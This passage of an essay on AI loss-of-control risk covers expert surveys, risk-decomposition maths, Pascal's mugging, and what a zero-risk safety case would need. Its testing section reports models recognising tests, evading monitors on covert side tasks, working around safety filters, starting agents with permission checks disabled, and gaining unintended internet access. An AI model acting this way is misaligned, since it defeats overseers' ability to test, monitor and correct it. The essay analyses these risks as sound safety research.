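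Other questions produced larger inconsistencies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks.

The biggest effect came from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with college graduates. The graduates' estimates of AI risk were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

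This is a good reason to wonder whether people who write "5%" mean it. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would have entered 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). If the lightning effect were general, more experience with small odds should have lowered their answers. Both points make it less likely that the 5% is just a slip, but they don't show that it is accurate.

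### Who answers, and what they know

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before a Harvard event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, but they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their question differed slightly from the one the AI researchers answered.

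AI Impacts took more care with its invitation, which mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was still 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines, so people already worried about AI can't have produced it alone. But 85% of the people contacted didn't reply. If all of them would have answered zero, the median for the whole group would be zero. That is far-fetched, but the survey can't rule out that they would have given lower estimates than those who replied.

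The quality of the answers is also a problem. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

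Some people who answer 0% may also be considering only a rogue superintelligence, and not other ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore dismiss the whole danger. He is more concerned that very capable AI will help people discover a cheap technology that can end civilisation, even if the AI does what its users ask.

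In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Of the 4,260 researchers in their sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

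These results suggest that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but they don't contradict the 5% median. Somebody can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. Another 4% named alignment and control, 4% named the concentration of power and 7% named jobs, all of which relate to people losing control. The sample includes only about 4% of the nearly 100,000 people O'Donovan and colleagues invited.

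### Agreement without evidence

Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Adding their answers to the human surveys as 241 more expert opinions would therefore be a mistake, because it would partly count the same opinions twice. Human experts also read each other's estimates, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems too.

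### Why nobody has a track record

Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts by comparing hundreds of them with how often it rained, but nobody can do this for the permanent loss of human control. If it has happened by 2100, there may be nobody left who can use the result. If it hasn't, estimates of 0.38% and 10% will both look reasonable.

Experts' forecasts about nearer events offer an indirect check on how reliable their risk estimates are. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. So within three years, a large group of experts turned out to be badly wrong about which abilities would come first in their own field.

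More recent forecasts will be easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This came close but didn't count, because the models had already been released. A good record on questions like this would be a reason to take a forecaster more seriously, though predicting a regulation is very different from predicting what will happen to civilisation.

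### How a mean and a median can differ

People often estimate the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argues that this method hides something important when people are very unsure about each step.

Bates adapted a six-step model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Assuming that somebody invents AGI, the steps are that:

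1. people have strong incentives to build and use it;
2. aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive;
3. nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic (which would be misuse, a different risk);
4. the AI gets opportunities to do a lot of damage;
5. it permanently disempowers nearly everyone;
6. this is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the average answers gives:

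0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187

That is a risk of 18.7%. Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord devised to estimate how common alien civilisations are. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of all the results multiplied together, was about 1.6%.

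A smaller example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and for each step half the experts say 90% and half say 1%. Picking answers at random gives:

| Answers picked | How often | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% |
| One of each | 50% | 0.9% |
| 1% and 1% | 25% | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.9%, but the mean is about 21%. The median is low because a low answer for either step makes the result low, even if the other answer is high. The mean is higher because both answers are high in a quarter of cases.

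Bates concludes that people probably live in a world where the risk is low, and calls 1.6% the best estimate. The first claim follows from the model, but the second is doubtful. Suppose one of two identical-looking pills is harmless and the other has a 40% chance of killing whoever takes it. Somebody who picks one at random has a 20% chance of dying, although neither pill carries a 20% risk. That mean is the right number for deciding whether to take a pill. The spread matters for deciding whether to pay a chemist to find out which pill is which. Bates recommends this kind of research for AI, which is the best part of the argument.

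The model has other limits, most of which Bates points out. The respondents came from a community that already worries about AI. The method assumes the steps are independent and considers only one AI system and one route, an AI that escapes control. Bates also changed every answer of 0% to 1%, and every 100% to 99%, on the grounds that nobody could have meant complete certainty. So if anyone did believe a step was impossible, the model left that belief out. If Bates had kept the zeros, a single one would have made the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were.

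### Whether "nonzero" is trivial

None of these surveys establishes how large the risk is. A sceptic may also say that showing the risk is "not zero" is uninformative, because almost anything has some chance of happening. If Cromwell's rule excludes a zero probability even for the moon being made of cheese, then a nonzero risk from AI could be just as negligible.

The sceptic is right that a nonzero risk could be very small, but "nonzero" is still a proper answer to somebody who has said "zero". People will also act on a low probability if the stakes are large enough and the precaution is easy enough. Bates imagines a doctor saying that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death. Most people would think hard before agreeing, although they would almost certainly survive.

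In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in risk × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

The case for a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk. Spending money to prevent a 10% risk is pointless if nobody can reduce it, but even a risk of one in 100,000 may be worth removing if that costs little. Bates argues that so many cheap, useful things remain to be done about AI that it hardly matters yet whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

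### Pascal's mugging

This reasoning becomes absurd if the stakes can be as large as anyone likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue featuring Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century philosopher who argued for betting that God exists.

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in another universe. If the listener thinks the chance of this is one in a trillion, the $10 saves 1,000 lives in expectation, more than any charity could save with the same money. If the listener thinks the chance is much smaller, the stranger can promise to save more lives. As long as the chance isn't zero, some promise seems large enough to make up for the low probability.

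A tiny chance of a vast harm is not by itself a sufficient reason to act. If it were, people would have to obey anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster. They would also have to both stop AI and continue it. Stopping AI has some chance of preventing extinction, but it also has some chance of causing it, for example if a pandemic kills everyone because nobody had the AI that could have produced a cure. Since both chances are above zero, knowing that a risk is nonzero isn't enough to decide whether to stop AI.

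Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. One proposal is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises, since a stranger who claims to control a quadrillion lives is less believable than one who claims to control ten. This works only if the probability shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't obvious why it always should. Another is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but many risks that are each below it can add up to one well above it.

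Pascal's mugging is a fair objection to anyone who wants to stop AI only because the risk isn't zero. It is a much weaker objection to someone who thinks the risk is 5%, or even the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is about one in 260. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. There are also reasons to think people could lose control in some of the ways proposed, whereas the stranger in the mugging offers only a promise. A critic can reply that the surveys are too unreliable to support even 0.38%, but the disagreement is then about the size of the risk.

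### When the size has to be argued

Suppose there are eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries. Extinction would then be a loss of $8 quadrillion, and a precaution would have to reduce the risk by at least this much to be worth its cost:

| Cost of the precaution | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
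| $8 million | One in a billion |
| $8 billion | One in a million |
| $8 trillion | One in 1,000 |

For somebody who puts the risk at 5%, an $8 trillion slowdown would be worth it if it removed a fiftieth of that risk. For somebody who accepts 0.38%, it would have to remove more than a quarter. If LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is right, the slowdown wouldn't be worth it even if it removed the risk completely. At this price, people who agree that the risk isn't zero can reasonably disagree about what to do, and each needs to defend their estimate.

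The table counts only deaths among people alive today. It leaves out a future in which everyone survives but has no say, which is harder to value. Counting future generations would make the loss far larger and justify far more spending, but the larger the assumed loss, the more the argument resembles the stranger's.

Even the $8 million precaution requires some argument about the size of the risk, since a risk of one in a trillion is also nonzero. Knowing only that the risk is nonzero is enough to reject the claim that there is none, and it gives people a reason to keep looking for evidence. Some precautions, such as preparing hospitals to work on paper and having operators practise a shutdown, also help in ordinary failures, so they may be worth paying for even if humanity is in no danger of losing control. Much more drastic measures, such as halting AI development or giving a government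 new powers over it, require an estimate of how much they would lower the risk and how much new risk they would create.

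## What a complete technical case for zero risk would have to contain

Someone who thinks no risk remains could try to prove it with a safety case, a format engineers already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and some AI developers now write similar documents.

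### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an engineer has to show that a lift won't fall. The claim is that the lift stays up even if one of its four cables breaks. The evidence is a test in which a single cable held twice the weight of a full lift, and a log of monthly inspections. The argument connecting them is that any one cable can hold the lift, and inspectors will find a broken cable before the others break. A critic can attack the evidence if the test used a newer cable, or the argument if all four cables hang from the same rusty beam.

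A safety case is hard to check without an argument connecting its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found that one framework for AI safety cases supported the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. Readers then have to guess why passing certain tests would mean there is no risk.

Safety cases normally aim for an acceptable risk, not zero. British law, for example, asks employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which allows some to remain. But nothing in the format rules out a more ambitious claim. For zero risk, the claim at the top would have to be something like this:

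> No technology that anyone builds, now or in the future, and nothing anyone does with it, can in any way cause a lasting loss of people's collective ability to choose and change the course of their civilisation.

A complete case for zero risk would have to cover power grids and AI, criminals, armies and careful companies, and machines that nobody has thought of yet. By comparison, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2.

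A case for the full claim would have to meet six requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| A complete list of routes | A proof that every way of losing control falls under a route on the list |
| A barrier across each route that cannot fail | A physical law or a mathematical proof, with evidence that its assumptions hold in the real world |
| No common cause that defeats several barriers | An analysis of everything the barriers share, such as software, staff and electricity |
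| Validity as technology changes | An argument that holds however capable machines become, or a barrier that stops anyone building machines it doesn't cover |
| Cover for deliberate human choices | A demonstration that the barriers hold even against the people who own and run them |
| Independent checking | Reviews by people who have full access, no stake in the result and the freedom to publish |

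### A list with nothing missing

A complete list of routes to losing control is easy to write if the categories are broad enough. For example, every loss of control either involves AI or doesn't. Chin and colleagues' four conditions give a more useful list, since under their definition anyone who loses control has lost at least one of them. But somebody would then have to protect each condition, such as humanity's ability to sense what is going on, against everything that might ever damage it. A narrower route, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory, is easier to block, but logic alone can't show that a list of narrow routes is complete.

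Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams search separately, and the same method would work for routes to loss of control. Suppose the first team lists 20 routes, the second lists 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found three-quarters of the first team's routes. If it also found three-quarters of all routes, there are 18/0.75 = 24 in total. The two lists contain 23 different routes, so about one is missing.

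That estimate assumes every route is equally easy to think of. Both teams will tend to miss the ones that are hard to imagine, so the true number is probably higher. Two identical lists would be encouraging evidence that the teams had found every route, but they wouldn't prove it.

Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the company's computers and undermining decisions in major governments. One of its main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that these pathways cover enough of the danger.

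In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz thinks the list is decent but rejects that claim. Preparing for eight known dangers does little to show that a developer could handle a ninth, much as answering exam questions seen in advance does little to show that a student knows the rest of the subject. He also objects that the list concentrates on intentional harm. He thinks most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental, including some accidental corruption of the training process.

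### Barriers that cannot fail

Each route then needs a barrier that is certain to hold. Several good but fallible barriers aren't enough, as with Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories. The collider physicists could rely on physical laws, but no known law or proof prevents voters and companies from handing over decisions for convenience.

Fallible barriers can also fail together. Suppose a route has three barriers and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if 1% of each barrier's failures come from something that defeats all three, that happens about one time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

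In Anthropic's July break-ins, two barriers were missing at once. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Much more therefore depended on another company's test environment, which contained a mistake.

A barrier also gives no protection while it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Any safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong during that time.

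Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may need the same institutions and infrastructure both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. An analyst who counted prevention and recovery as separate barriers would then underestimate the risk.

### Keeping the case true

Engineers update a safety case from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because aircraft don't crash in tests.

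AI developers have less time to keep their cases up to date. For its first report of this kind, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October. A two-month delay matters little for a bridge, but a leading AI company may release another model in that time.

A case for zero risk has to hold for models that nobody has designed yet, whereas a developer can write a new report for each model. A sound proof that dangerous machines are impossible would cover those future models. Without one, inspectors would have to stop people from ever building a machine that the case doesn't cover, without missing a single laboratory for as long as civilisation lasts.

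The case must also cover people who want to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 left out threats in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role. That is reasonable for a report on one model's behaviour, but a case for zero risk can't leave out dictators, criminals or owners who remove a safeguard to save money.

Meeting this requirement may be impossible without giving up some of the control that the barrier is supposed to protect, because control includes the ability to change goals. If people can remove the barrier, the risk isn't zero, because they may one day do so. Making it impossible to remove would permanently take one choice away from them, as a constitution that no one could amend would. That loss might be acceptable, since it is far less serious than losing the future. But the builders would have to be certain that no later generation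 would need to reverse their decision.

### Checking by outsiders

A safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

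Outside reviewers have disagreed with an AI developer about the strength of its case. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A different Anthropic report concluded that the risk from AI automating research was also very low, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion.

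These reviews were not fully independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. They say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's August report also contains a review by Claude, which was in effect assessing itself.

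A case for zero risk would need reviewers who could see everything and publish without permission. Even they might miss a mistake, so their approval would reduce doubt about the argument but not remove it.

### Why testing cannot reach zero

A developer might hope to avoid all this by testing a system until no doubt remains. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the one for which:

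(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and no number of tests brings the limit to zero. A single failure in three million tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

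By this rule, the clean records of Opus 5.5 (300 runs) and GPT-5.5 (500 runs) in AISI's simulated scenarios are compatible with true rates as high as 1% and 0.6%. The real limits are probably higher, because the runs reused the same 100 scenarios and so weren't fully independent.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that would fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

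Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write separate programs and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. A wrong majority would be very unlikely if the programs failed independently, but nobody could assume that they did, because experiments had found that programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Testing the combined system for joint failures would take as long as testing a single program.

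Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose somebody starts out knowing almost nothing about a program, and it then runs for T hours without failing. They calculated that the chance of its running for another t hours without failing is roughly:

T/(T + t)

If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for a year without failing, it has about an even chance of another such year. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as careful design or a good record with similar programs, could justify more confidence, but they didn't think it could show that a program would fail less than once in a billion hours.

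Testers can sometimes run fewer tests by making each one harder than real life. If a bridge holds twice its heaviest expected load, engineers don't need to drive three million lorries over it. This works because they know what makes a load dangerous. Nobody knows which situation would be hardest for an AI system, or whether the hardest one for this year's model will also be the hardest for next year's.

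The 3/n rule also requires the tests to represent real use, and a system that recognises tests breaks this assumption. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide any information, so the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 30 million tests instead of three million. If it recognises all of them, it could pass every one and still misbehave every time in real use.

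Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 taking actions such as working around safety filters or starting other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model was trying to finish users' tasks, and the company found no overtly malicious actions. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100,000 such cases in a billion outputs, and the measured rate excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

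None of these methods tests for loss of control directly, because nobody can give advanced AI to three million civilisations and count how many lose control. Testers can measure only the steps that might lead to it, so a case for zero risk still needs an argument that they have found the right steps.

### The level of risk that developers claim

Anthropic's own reports make a much weaker claim than zero risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for reports that the company might later have to produce. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but it said such standards wouldn't be good enough for much more capable ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that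 November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk for the newest models remained low.

The table shows how Anthropic has rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe:

| Date | Models | Risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
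| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | The Next Web |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Mowshowitz |

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had made it less certain. That is a sensible response to learning that an argument may be flawed. But one reader may take "low" to mean one in 100 while another takes it to mean one in 100,000, and without numbers, nobody can add one company's risk to another's to get a total.

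Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic arrived at its August verdict. It divided misalignment into kinds, such as those it already knows about and those it may have missed. For each kind, the risk is:

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is zero only if each of these products has a factor of zero. For the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about, the chance of occurrence can't be zero, because its models have already misbehaved. So either that misbehaviour must be unable to cause a catastrophe, or the safeguards must prevent every catastrophe it could cause. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

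Because the products are added, the total also can't be lower than any one of them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low rather than very low, so the overall risk can't be very low.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving signs. The company acknowledges that it could be wrong about this, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. The claims in an argument can therefore have a common cause of failure, just as a set of barriers can.

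Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. He writes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one set of tests, and that the company didn't discover this until the events at OpenAI prompted a large review. He still accepts "low" as a fair rating for current models, and he praises Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have withheld.

### A weaker case that someone could make

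A sceptic has a better chance of defending a narrower claim with a stated limit, such as:

> The chance that AI systems no more capable than today's best will cause humanity to lose control by the end of 2027 is below one in 10,000.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) already has a category for claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. The conditional claim here is false if the chance turns out to be one in 5,000, so critics have something definite to dispute.

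The best support for a claim of zero risk would probably be evidence that today's systems can't complete some essential step on each route to losing control. For a rogue AI, that step might be keeping its own power and computers running after people try to cut it off. Skilled testers would have to try hard to make the system succeed and find that it failed by a wide margin. They would also need reasons to think it wasn't failing on purpose.

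New systems could quickly erase that margin. Suppose the essential step required a time horizon 16 times as long as that of today's best models. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate, models would reach that length in four doublings, or a little over 14 months. The sceptic's claim covers only today's level of capability, so more capable systems would need a new case.

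The sceptic could then divide the one in 10,000 among the ways of being wrong:

| Source of risk | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Routes on the list | 2 in 100,000 |
| Routes missing from the list | 3 in 100,000 |
| A flaw in the argument | 5 in 100,000 |
| **Total** | **10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000** |

The allowance for a flaw would be right if there were a 1% chance that the argument was flawed and, in that case, a 0.5% chance of losing control before the deadline. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the allowance alone would have to be five times the whole limit. These figures are invented, and a real sceptic would have to defend each one. But critics could then say which figure seemed too low, and the sceptic could look for evidence about it.

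The sceptic should also say in advance what evidence would show that the claim was no longer reliable. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of lost control appear only in research, and at level 4, incidents in real use are widespread and cause measurable harm. A sceptic might agree to withdraw the claim at level 3, where several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. Without such a commitment, the sceptic would be tempted to explain away each new incident.

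The claim has to cover every developer's systems together. If 20 developers each showed that their own systems carried a risk just below one in 10,000 a year, the combined risk could still be close to one in 500 a year. Arguments by comparison help even less. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes arguments that a system is no worse than some baseline. If the baseline is what competitors already sell, every company could pass while all their systems were dangerous.

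Failures of complex technology and a gradual handover of decisions would each need a separate argument. The argument about the handover would have to put an upper limit on the chance that people pass the point of no return by the end of 2027. Showing that a handover lasting decades can't be complete by then would not be enough, because people might pass that point long before they had lost all their influence.
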